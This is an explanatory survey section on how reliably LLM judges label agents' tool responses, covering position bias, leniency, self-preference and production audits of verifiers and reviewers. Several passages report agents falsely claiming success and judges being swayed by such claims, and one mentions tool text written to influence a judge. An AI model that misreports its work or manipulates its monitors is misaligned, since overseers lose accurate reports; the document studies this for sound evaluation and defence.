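*Bias* is a systematic lean in a judge's labels that remains when the correct label is held fixed. Averaging over repeated runs reduces random errors, which vary from run to run, but it doesn't reduce bias because the same lean appears every time.

Most tests for bias use two versions of a case that share a correct label and differ in one detail that shouldn't matter. A model doesn't always answer the same way twice, so some labels will change even if the detail has no effect. A good test therefore also reruns the unchanged version for comparison. Few researchers have run such tests on tool responses. The closest evidence comes from text classification and from judges of whole agent runs. Some also comes from chat answers, where judges may behave differently.

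### The order of the options

T-Eval's prompt always lists success first, under the letter A. A judge that tends to choose the first option would therefore look lenient, and you couldn't tell from its score whether the cause was leniency or the order of the options.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested for this bias in judges that rate texts by choosing one of five scores, each with a description. They listed the scores in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. The table shows the results for news summaries.

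| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias differs between models, so developers have to measure it for their own judge. With T-Eval's five labels, five orders are enough to put each label under each letter once. An unbiased judge would then choose A in 20% of its answers, whatever the mix of successes and failures in the test.

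Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging scores over different orders also helped the more biased judges agree with people. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten did, and five gave 87%, while running one order ten times gave only 8%. T-Eval's labels can't be averaged like scores, so a developer would have to take the most common label over several orders. Xu and colleagues didn't test that method.

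*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of ten recent models. The models sorted 200 sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The researchers then reversed the numbering of the classes and counted how many sentences changed class. They also ran the original prompt twice to measure random variation. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

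| Model | Labels changed by a rerun | Labels changed by reversed numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% |

Reversing the numbers changed significantly more labels than a rerun did for six of the ten models, but not for Qwen3.7-Plus. Reversal changed 15.5% of Qwen3.7-Plus's labels and 10.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Without the rerun, Qwen3.7-Plus would have seemed to have the larger order effect, although nearly all of its changes may be random.

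The position of worked examples can matter even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 61.5% of its labels when the examples came after the sentence being labelled or on both sides of it, and placing them all after it lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points. Developers who use examples should probably put them before the tool response.

Two published methods for correcting order effects didn't reduce them here. Using fewer classes was the only change to the prompt or model that consistently improved both accuracy and stability. But Xu and colleagues found that five of their six judges had a stronger position bias with two options than with three or five. Merging T-Eval's failure labels into one might therefore make a judge more accurate without making it less sensitive to order.

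### Leaning towards success or failure

To measure leniency, a developer needs tool responses that are known to be successes or failures. The judge is lenient if the share of failures it accepts is larger than the share of successes it rejects. Comparing the raw numbers of mistakes can mislead, because a test with more failures gives the judge more chances to accept one.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 judges, each pairing one of six judging methods with one of five models, on 931 runs in which agents operated phone apps. Human annotators marked 492 runs as successes and 439 as failures. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

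They then looked for runs that at least four of five existing methods had misjudged when using the same model. With GPT-5-mini they found 48, of which 30 were successes judged to be failures and 18 were failures judged to be successes. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B they found 78, of which 7 were successes judged to be failures and 71 were failures judged to be successes.

The reasons differed too. GPT-5-mini often relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. In one run, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, so the last screenshot didn't show the folder. Qwen often ignored a condition in the task or accepted a partial result. When the task was to find the nearest car park, it accepted any car park.

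Whether a judge is strict or lenient depends on the method as well as the model, so the results don't show that GPT judges are strict and Qwen judges are lenient in general. The next table gives error rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Judging method | Successes rejected | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Simple prompt with up to 48 screenshots | 5% | 14% |
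| GPT-5-mini | Every sub-goal must pass | 36% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Simple prompt with up to 48 screenshots | 8% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Every sub-goal must pass | 18% | 22% |

GPT-5-mini was lenient with the simple prompt, which the analysis of shared mistakes left out. It became very strict when a run had to pass every sub-goal. Requiring only 80% of the sub-goals raised its accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%. The judge's stated confidence wouldn't have provided a usable threshold, since at least 95% of its verdicts with the simple prompt were marked "high" confidence.

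Other studies of agent judges also differ on the direction of the bias. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by agents that used computers and phones. The judges accepted three failures for every success they rejected. The set contained more failures than successes, but after adjusting for that, the judges were still a little over twice as likely to accept a failure as to reject a success. The judge chosen for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of tool-calling agents that work with images, was strict. It passed 2 of the 56 runs that people had marked as failures and failed 12 of the 44 that people had marked as successes.

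Judges can be extremely lenient when failures are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs, about 7.5% of which was invalid. Most of the models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. Rejecting any item that at least four models labelled invalid raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid items.

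That veto rule also gave better estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote after the researchers had repaired missing answers. A regression that estimated each judge's error rates from human-labelled examples reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. Like the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, the regression improves the overall count but not the individual labels.

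A judge that seems to flag too many answers may be finding real errors, so its flags need checking before anyone calls it biased. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges checked answers against source documents after the researchers had introduced a false claim. Some judges flagged answers that had avoided the claim. Human reviewers examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no clear false alarms. Twenty-two answers contained a different real error, two had the wrong gold label and one was unclear. By contrast, Mohammadi's 8B judge was clearly over-flagging, since it flagged the correct scripted runs too.

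### Favouring output from the same model family

A judge may rate its own model's output too generously, but higher ratings alone don't prove this, because the output might be better or its mistakes might be harder to notice. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for wrong answers from an equally capable model.

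Wang, Gu and colleagues used a similar control for their phone agents, two of which ran on the same models as two of the judges. For each judge, they calculated the share of failures it accepted from its own model's agent and from the other agents. They then subtracted the same gap for judges that used other models:

$$D = (F_{\text{own}}-F_{\text{others}})_{\text{this judge}} - (F_{\text{own}}-F_{\text{others}})_{\text{other judges}}$$

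$F$ is the share of failed runs that a judge accepts, and "own" refers to the same agent in both brackets. GPT-5-mini accepted 23.3% of its own agent's failures and 8.7% of the others'. The other judges had nearly the same gap, so this is weak evidence of favouritism: $D$ was only 2.1 points and could easily be zero. For Qwen, $D$ was −8.8 points, so it was harsher on its own agent.

In one possible exception, $D$ for GPT-5-mini was 11.0 points with the simple prompt alone (95% interval 0.8 to 21.0). This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the estimate rests on 56 failed runs and is one of four the researchers reported.

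In tests of tool calls, *From Text to Voice* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give higher scores to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Evidence of favouritism is stronger for written answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, and scoring rubrics didn't help. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them as their own.

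These results may not carry over to tool responses, because an ordinary program usually writes the response. In T-Eval's prompt, a judge could recognise its own model's style only in the goal and arguments. The risk is greater when the tool is itself a language model, such as a search tool that writes summaries. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from another model family, but its general strictness still needs checking.

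### ToolFailBench: fixed rules and two judges

Soni (2026) tested for family favouritism in *ToolFailBench*, a benchmark of how agents use tool responses. Its 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value, such as a share price, that differs from the one the model probably remembers. The final answer therefore shows whether the agent used the response. The other 250 are controls that the agent should answer without a tool.

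Each run receives one label. When a tool is needed, the options are:

- *Correct*: the agent called the expected tool and used the data.
- *Tool-Skip*: the agent made no valid call.
- *Result-Ignore*: the agent called the tool but didn't use the data.
- *Output-Fabrication*: the agent added invented details that were not in the response.

The labels for the controls are "correct", "Unnecessary-Tool-Use" and "wrong answer", which all describe what the agent did. Under T-Eval, a tool response that the agent ignored could still be labelled a success.

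Three raters label every run. A program with fixed rules checks whether the agent made a call, whether the answer contains the returned value, and whether it contains unsupported details. A Qwen3.5 judge works through the possible labels in order, and a GLM-4.7 judge has to quote evidence before choosing one. The final label is the one most raters chose. When all three disagreed, which happened in 1.5% of cases, the program's label was used.

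The table gives results for five of the 19 models in the main comparison. The first four columns of figures cover tasks that need a tool, and the last covers the controls.

| Model | Correct | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
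| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The best models rarely ignored a response, and most of their failures came from not calling the tool. The Llama models called tools on most of the controls but skipped them in over 20% of the tasks that needed one.

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, was 0.65 between the rules and the Qwen judge, 0.66 between the rules and the GLM judge, and 0.77 between the two judges. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.69 for all three, ranging from 0.51 in finance to 0.78 in real estate. The two judges overruled the rules in 8.4% of cases, often because an answer gave the right value in different words. The average share of correct tool use was 75.0% by majority vote and 71.1% by the rules alone.

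For unnecessary calls, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.23, although the raters agreed in 95% of cases. Soni attributes this to the label's rarity, which lowers kappa. But a program can read from the trace whether the agent made a call, so there is little reason to let two judges outvote the program on that point.

To test for favouritism, Soni compared the share of runs that each judge marked correct:

| Models tested | Qwen judge | GLM judge | Difference |
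|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Qwen-family models | 71.45% | 77.44% | −5.99 points |
| 11 other models | 69.75% | 75.92% | −6.16 points |

The Qwen judge was about six points stricter on both groups, so it showed no sign of favouring its own family. Changing the judge still moved scores by more than the gap between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The two judges had different prompts, so the six-point difference may come partly from the wording. The agreement figures can't show which judge was right, because all three raters could make the same mistakes.

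### Stated reasoning and confident wording

An agent often explains what it is doing and says when it has finished. Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested how much judges depend on this text by removing it from the runs. They compared the resulting changes with those from an ordinary rerun.

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with the same input | 6–9% | Little or none |
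| Different choice of screenshots | 5–7% | Less than 0.5 points |
| Agent's reasoning removed | 11.6% | 1.8 points |
| Reasoning and description of actions removed | 22.7% | 7.2 points |

The judges relied on the text much more than on the screenshots. Sun, Cheng and colleagues think this is why judges accept failed runs that end with a claim of success. This is plausible, but removing the text also removes useful facts, as the loss of accuracy shows. A more direct test would add a false claim of success to a failed run and change nothing else. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve Ghafouri's judges overall, but they could already read complete tool responses.

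The researchers suggest, but didn't test, telling the judge to verify that the task is complete. They trained two open models on about 100,000 judgements, with a second stage aimed at false claims of success. The larger model caught 86.2% of failures, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 88.9%, at a small fraction of the cost. On a set of especially deceptive runs, it caught 60.1% of failures and Claude caught 69.7%. Fine-tuned judges can learn an artefact of their training data, as happened on ALFAgent, but here the reduced leniency carried over to other benchmarks.

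Wording that adds no information can also influence judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured an authoritative tone or fluent style regardless of correctness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless filler to answers and measured bias towards the longer versions. The bias score was 0.547 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Both results concern general text, and results for tool responses may differ because they are often plain data.

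A developer could test whether claims of success sway the judge by adding "Request completed successfully" to responses that don't achieve the goal. If a weather tool returns a list of hotels, the added sentence doesn't change the correct label. Any increase in "success" labels beyond what occurs when the judge is rerun on the unchanged responses would therefore be bias. Leaving out the agent's reasoning, as T-Eval does, doesn't remove claims of success from the tool's response.

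### Disagreement between runs and formats

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. Wang, Gu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge the same 100 runs three times at this setting, and its verdict changed on 4 of them. GPT-5-mini, whose temperature users can't set, changed its verdict on 6. The variation has little effect on an average over many cases, but an agent that acts on each label may take a different next step.

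As with the planted errors, voting can't correct mistakes that the votes share. If each pair of votes has a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ votes are worth about this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Nine votes are equivalent to only 1.05 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.36 at 0.7.

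Different models also often vote the same way. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the larger pool was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one. Labels are more reliable when strong judges agree, so a developer could accept those labels and have a person review the rest.

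Scoring instructions can affect a judge's accuracy more than temperature or step-by-step reasoning. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges score planned tool calls and compared the scores with those of a program. Temperature changed agreement with the program by at most 0.25 points, and step-by-step reasoning by at most 0.3. Giving separate instructions for each criterion raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and agent. For another, the gain was smaller and became a loss on hard requests. Showing the correct calls made two strong judges worse, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges didn't see tool responses, so these figures are only a rough guide to labelling them.

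The same judge can give conflicting results in different rating formats. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had judges score chat answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B, the scores and comparisons conflicted for 23.3% of pairs. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, reduced this to 14.9%.

A developer could run an equivalent check on tool responses by asking the judge in one call whether the response achieved the goal, and in another to choose one of T-Eval's five labels. If the judge answers "yes" and then chooses "input error", at least one answer is wrong. The developer can find such contradictions in live traffic without gold labels, then have a person label those responses.

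## Labels in working systems

Few organisations have published how reliable their labels for tool responses are in real use. The most detailed evidence comes from an audit of scientific tools, an audit of one company's judge, and the logs of coding agents. Several experiments also measure whether agents do better when something checks their tool calls, though most use simulated tasks.

### An audit of scientific tools

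ToolUniverse is a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. An agent reaches each database through a wrapper, a small program that passes on the request and returns some or all of the reply. For *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, published in September 2026, researchers looked for silent errors in 63 of the underlying databases and resources:

1. A Gemini model read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each one, and listed places where information might go missing.
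2. The team turned each suspicion into a query for an agent, without hinting that anything might be wrong.
3. The Gemini model read the log of each run and judged whether the suspected failure had occurred. Each suspicion got three to five runs.
4. Two of the authors checked 198 test cases by hand, covering 15 of the databases.

They confirmed 91 failures, or 46% of the cases they checked. Of these, 52 arose in the database's API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem (38 occurrences), followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20). The agent's misreading accounted for only five, including one where it mistook a score of 500 on a logarithmic scale for a raw count.

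Every test case targeted a suspected fault, so the 46% is not an estimate of how often these tools fail in ordinary use. The paper also describes the 15 databases as randomly chosen in one place and as chosen based on documented candidate failures in another.

The paper doesn't report how often the reviewers overturned the model's judgement, the figure that matters most to anyone who wants to use a model this way. The 107 unconfirmed cases don't give this figure, because the model may have rejected many of them itself. The model had also proposed the failures that it later judged, which may have biased its judgements towards finding them.

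The audit shows how much evidence a judge may need. One wrapper returns at most 1,000 records from a database with over 61,000 entries, and another drops the fields that describe a genome's quality. A judge that saw only T-Eval's four fields would have little reason to suspect either response. The researchers found these gaps by comparing the wrapper's output with the raw API response and the database's own website. Most developers could make this comparison once for each tool, but not for each call.

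### A company's judge that disagreed with people

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examines a judge that was already in use in a company's software. The software turns questions about a customer table into database queries. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the question, the table's structure, the query and the first ten rows of the result, and decided whether the query answered the question, which is close to labelling a tool response.

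Analysts had noticed that the judge was rejecting sensible queries. Two authors labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged, and another 200 chosen at random. The table gives each judge's agreement with these labels.

| Judge | Kappa, mostly flagged queries | Kappa, random queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (in use) | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |
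| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

In the mostly flagged set, GPT-4o-mini rejected 77% of the queries that people considered correct. About two thirds of these false alarms came from one column of the table, in which the codes A to E and "z" are all valid. When the result contained "E" or "z", the model rejected the query for including invalid grades, although the question didn't require excluding any.

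Hiding the result rows from the judge removed 93 of 98 such false alarms. But the judge then accepted 60% of the bad queries, up from 14%, so the overall improvement was modest (a kappa of 0.37). In Ghafouri's medical tests, by contrast, showing judges the tool responses greatly reduced false alarms. A response probably helps only if the judge can interpret its values, so the tool's description should explain any unusual codes.

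Replacing the model worked much better than rewriting the prompt. The company now uses Qwen3.6-27B for routine queries, which costs about 1/300 as much per call as Opus. For important queries, it runs three of the stronger judges and sends the query to a person when they disagree. In the mostly flagged set, the three judges agreed on 90% of queries, and the kappa on those queries was 0.79. A majority vote over all the queries gave a kappa of 0.73, so the improvement came from leaving the hard cases to people.

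Adding the old judge, GPT-4o-mini, to the better GPT-5.4-mini didn't help. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4-mini was right 142 times and GPT-4o-mini 12 times. Liu and colleagues suggest checking this split before combining judges, since a lopsided split means the weaker judge adds only noise.

### Error messages that blame the agent

An explicit error message can also lead to the wrong label. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines 47,828 shell calls (commands that coding agents send to a computer's operating system) from production logs. Of these, 426 failed with a message that the command or code was badly written. In 306 of those failures (72%), the agent had written valid text, but the software that launches the command had altered it.

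A judge that reads the agent's call and the error message would probably label these cases "input error". "Internal error" fits better, because the fault lies in the connection to the tool and rewriting the command may not help. T-Eval's four fields don't give any judge enough information to distinguish the two reliably, but a program can do so by comparing the text the agent wrote with the text that reached the tool.

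Altered commands can also fail silently. When the launcher merged pairs of backslashes in a command, the wrong action ran with no reported error about 81% of the time.

### What monitoring products label

Companies that sell monitoring software for agents offer ready-made judges for tool calls, but their labels differ from T-Eval's and from each other's.

Splunk's Tool Error evaluator prompts a language model, such as GPT-4o-mini, to read the log of each tool call. The evaluator returns "true" if it finds an execution error and "false" otherwise, with a written explanation. "True" covers bad parameters, unavailable services, timeouts and missing permissions, so it combines T-Eval's input and internal errors. Users who want to separate them have to read the explanations or add another check. The evaluator's model calls may also increase costs.

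Arize's Tool Response Handling evaluator labels an agent's handling of a tool result as correct or incorrect, based on the user's request, the tool call, the result and the agent's output. Correct handling includes retrying after a rate limit, repairing a bad argument, and using the data without inventing details or revealing passwords. The agent would therefore be marked correct if it retried sensibly after an outage, and incorrect if it misquoted a perfect response. Arize has separate evaluators for the choice of tool and for its arguments.

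Neither company's documentation for these evaluators gives an accuracy figure. A customer would have to label a sample of their own traffic to find out how often the evaluators are right.

### Whether acting on a label helps

*Silent Review*, from IBM Research's Agent Lifecycle Toolkit, describes a component that looks for errors hidden behind a normal status code. It labels a response as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished, and passes the label to the agent. The developers tested it in a direct comparison on questions from BIRD, a set of SQL databases with questions written by people.

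| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Micro win rate (average over subsets) | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| Macro win rate (all questions pooled) | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| Average loops per question (micro) | 8.72 | 7.77 |

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agent still failed on almost nine in ten questions, and the successes include questions it only partly accomplished. The toolkit's documentation and its paper don't name the model used in this test or give the number of questions, so a margin of error can't be calculated. They also don't report how often the labels were right.

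The shorter loops may still require more model calls overall. If the component reviews one response in every loop, an average question takes about 15.5 model calls with the review and 8.7 without it.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the labels themselves helped. An agent that is told its result is incomplete will usually try again, and a second attempt may succeed even if the label was wrong. A fair test needs a third group of runs in which the agent gets the same number of warnings, but at random.

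*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes HEART, a system whose verifier passes or fails each tool result and explains any failure to a planner, which can then make a new plan. Removing the verifier lowered the pass rate on the ToolBench benchmark from 75.1% to 47.6%, and forbidding new plans lowered it to the same figure. Jin and colleagues didn't test new plans without the verifier's verdicts, so here too it's unclear how much the verifier's accuracy contributed.

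*Think Before You Act* (2026) includes the missing control. Its system checks a proposed change, such as cancelling a booking, before the tool runs, so it labels calls rather than responses. It is still the best available test of whether verdicts matter. Code checks facts in the tool's records, such as dates and amounts, and a judge answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If either finds a problem, the agent can revise the call. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on 50 simulated airline tasks.

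| Check on each change | Tasks solved | Warnings per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – |
| Warn once about every change | 50% | 1.00 |
| Judge only | 57% | 0.29 |
| Code only | 68% | 0.28 |
| Code and judge | 72% | 0.38 |

Indiscriminate warnings did not help, and most of the improvement came from code. Each setting ran only once, and the last two rows differ by just two tasks.

Another test, with three runs per task, gave a similar result for GPT-4.1. Warning about every change raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 26% to 28%, while the full check raised it to 40%. But with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, random warnings raised the share from 32% to 42%, as much as the full check did. This agent benefited from a second look, with no measurable difference from the accuracy of the warnings.

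A check can also reduce an agent's false claims of success without helping it complete more tasks. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed mechanical parts. An independent checker reduced the number of faulty parts they presented as finished, but they didn't produce more correct ones. In *RUIBench* (2026), telling robot agents which actions had failed reduced the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0%, but the robots still didn't complete more tasks. These differences are small and could come from very few runs.

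Labels for obvious errors may not help a strong agent much. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful and failed runs had similar rates of tool errors, which suggests that it usually recovered from errors it could see. A judge would be more useful for labeling silent errors.

### Correct calls that a reviewer breaks

A reviewer can also make an agent replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) used a second model to review GPT-4o's tool calls before they ran. The paper reports that the best reviewer corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct answers, which it calls a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1.

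That ratio can mislead, because most agents have many more correct answers to spoil than errors to correct. If $a$ is the share of calls that are right without a reviewer, $f$ the share of errors it fixes and $b$ the share of correct calls it breaks, the reviewer raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)f > ab, \quad\text{or}\quad a < \frac{f}{f+b}$$

With the reported rates, the limit is 76%. GPT-4o was right on 90.9% of ordinary requests, so these rates would have lowered its accuracy to about 84%. But Ta and colleagues report a rise to 91.8%, so they must have calculated the two rates differently. The formula still applies to any tool whose responses are mostly fine. If 95% of an agent's calls succeed, a judge has to fix more than 19% of the failures to make up for breaking 1% of the successes.

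A reviewer raised the average success rate on longer simulated customer-service tasks from 48.7% to 55.8%. All of the gain came from telecom support, where success rose from 41% to 64%, while results for airline and retail tasks fell slightly. *Think Before You Act* also reports its largest gains on the telecom tasks, but those gains disappeared when a different model played the customer, so gains in these simulations may depend on how the simulated customer behaves.

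### Retries that repeat a completed action

A retry after a timeout can repeat work that the tool has already done. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) measured how often this happens. The agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message, using simulated tools that sometimes timed out, saved only part of the data or returned old data.

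When faults were frequent and the agent retried immediately, it repeated an action in 72% of runs and completed the task in 64%. When the software first checked whether the action had taken effect, the agent repeated an action in 20% of runs and completed every task. Each condition had only 25 runs, but both differences are too large to be due to chance.

In a separate test with fewer faults, checking without ever retrying did about as well as checking and then retrying. Their success rates were about 80% and 72%, respectively, compared with 58% for retrying immediately. If repeating an action would do harm, a developer could therefore have the agent check the result and tell a person if the action seems not to have happened.

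The check needs to cover the whole result, because a program that looks only for a record would miss a partial failure, such as a record without its amount or status. The check also needs an "unknown" answer, because some databases take a while to show a change. Mansoor and colleagues add a unique key to each request, which lets a tool that supports such keys ignore a duplicate.

### Cost and delay

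The delay a check adds depends mainly on the model and on how often the agent has to revise its work. *AgentLoop* (2026), which describes a system for controlling tool-using agents, reports a much shorter delay than Ta and colleagues do.

| Check | Time or cost |
|---|---|
| Ta and colleagues, single tool calls | From 1.3 to 7.9 seconds per request |
| Ta and colleagues, long tasks | From 159 to 384 seconds per task |
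| *AgentLoop*, verification step | 0.13 to 0.32 seconds per request, at most 3.6% of the total |
| *Think Before You Act*, small specialised judge | Up to $0.0017 per task |
| *Think Before You Act*, commercial judges | $0.013 to $0.023 per task |

Ta and colleagues' reviewer could send a call back to the agent up to five times, so the delay includes time for the agent's revisions as well as the reviews. The slowest 5% of single calls took more than 22 seconds, which would be too long for many live services.

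The specialised judge in *Think Before You Act* costs less because it returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, which would suit a fixed list of labels. GPT-4.1, acting as the agent, solved about as many tasks with the 27-billion-parameter version of this judge as with the commercial judges. A developer can avoid the delay by labelling logs afterwards, for example with Arize's software, but the agent then can't act on the labels.

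### A pipeline that fits the evidence

No published experiment tests a complete pipeline for labelling tool responses, but the evidence supports applying rules first, then using a language model judge for responses the rules can't label, and having people check a sample.

Rules should label the cases that status codes and error flags settle, and confirm that the call took place, because judges can miss that it didn't. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second judge found 143 positive scores that the evidence didn't support. In some of these cases, the agent had only written out a tool call as text, and the first judge took it for a real one. Rules can also compare the call the agent wrote with the one the tool received. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, treats the results of fixed rules as the main verdict and uses a judge only for diagnosis, because the rules and the judge sometimes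 disagree.

Responses that look normal still have to go to the judge, because some errors are silent. These responses are usually most of the traffic, so rules save fewer judge calls than one might hope. A developer on a small budget could begin with the tools most likely to fail silently, which are those whose limits are neither disclosed nor checkable. Li and colleagues found this combination to be common among 721,320 public parameters. Empty results, results that stop at a round number such as 1,000, and calls that change something also deserve priority.

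Besides T-Eval's four fields, the judge should receive the tool's description and today's date. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), an untested proposal, advises treating the tool's text as untrusted evidence, not instructions, because a response could contain text written to influence the judge. A test call or a person can check cases that are unclear or on which several good judges disagree, as described earlier.

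People should also label a random sample of all responses, including those the judge called successes. On its own, a sample of mostly flagged cases would have given a false picture of how Liu and colleagues' judge performs in everyday use. Fiedler and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) show that a judge's error rates can differ between agents, so a new agent needs a new sample. The labellers need access to the original data source, as in the ToolUniverse audit, or they will miss the same absent fields as the judge. The developer can then use these labels to correct the measured error rate by the methods described earlier.

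Before the agent acts on any labels, the judge should run in the background, as *AgentTrustCI* recommends, while the developer records its delay, cost, unreadable answers and agreement with people. The developer can then randomly assign tasks to three groups: no check, the judge's labels, and random warnings at the same rate as the judge's. The developer should compare completed tasks, false claims of success and repeated actions across the groups. If random warnings help as much as the judge's labels, as they did for gpt-oss-120b, the developer can save the cost of the judge by having the agent look again without it.
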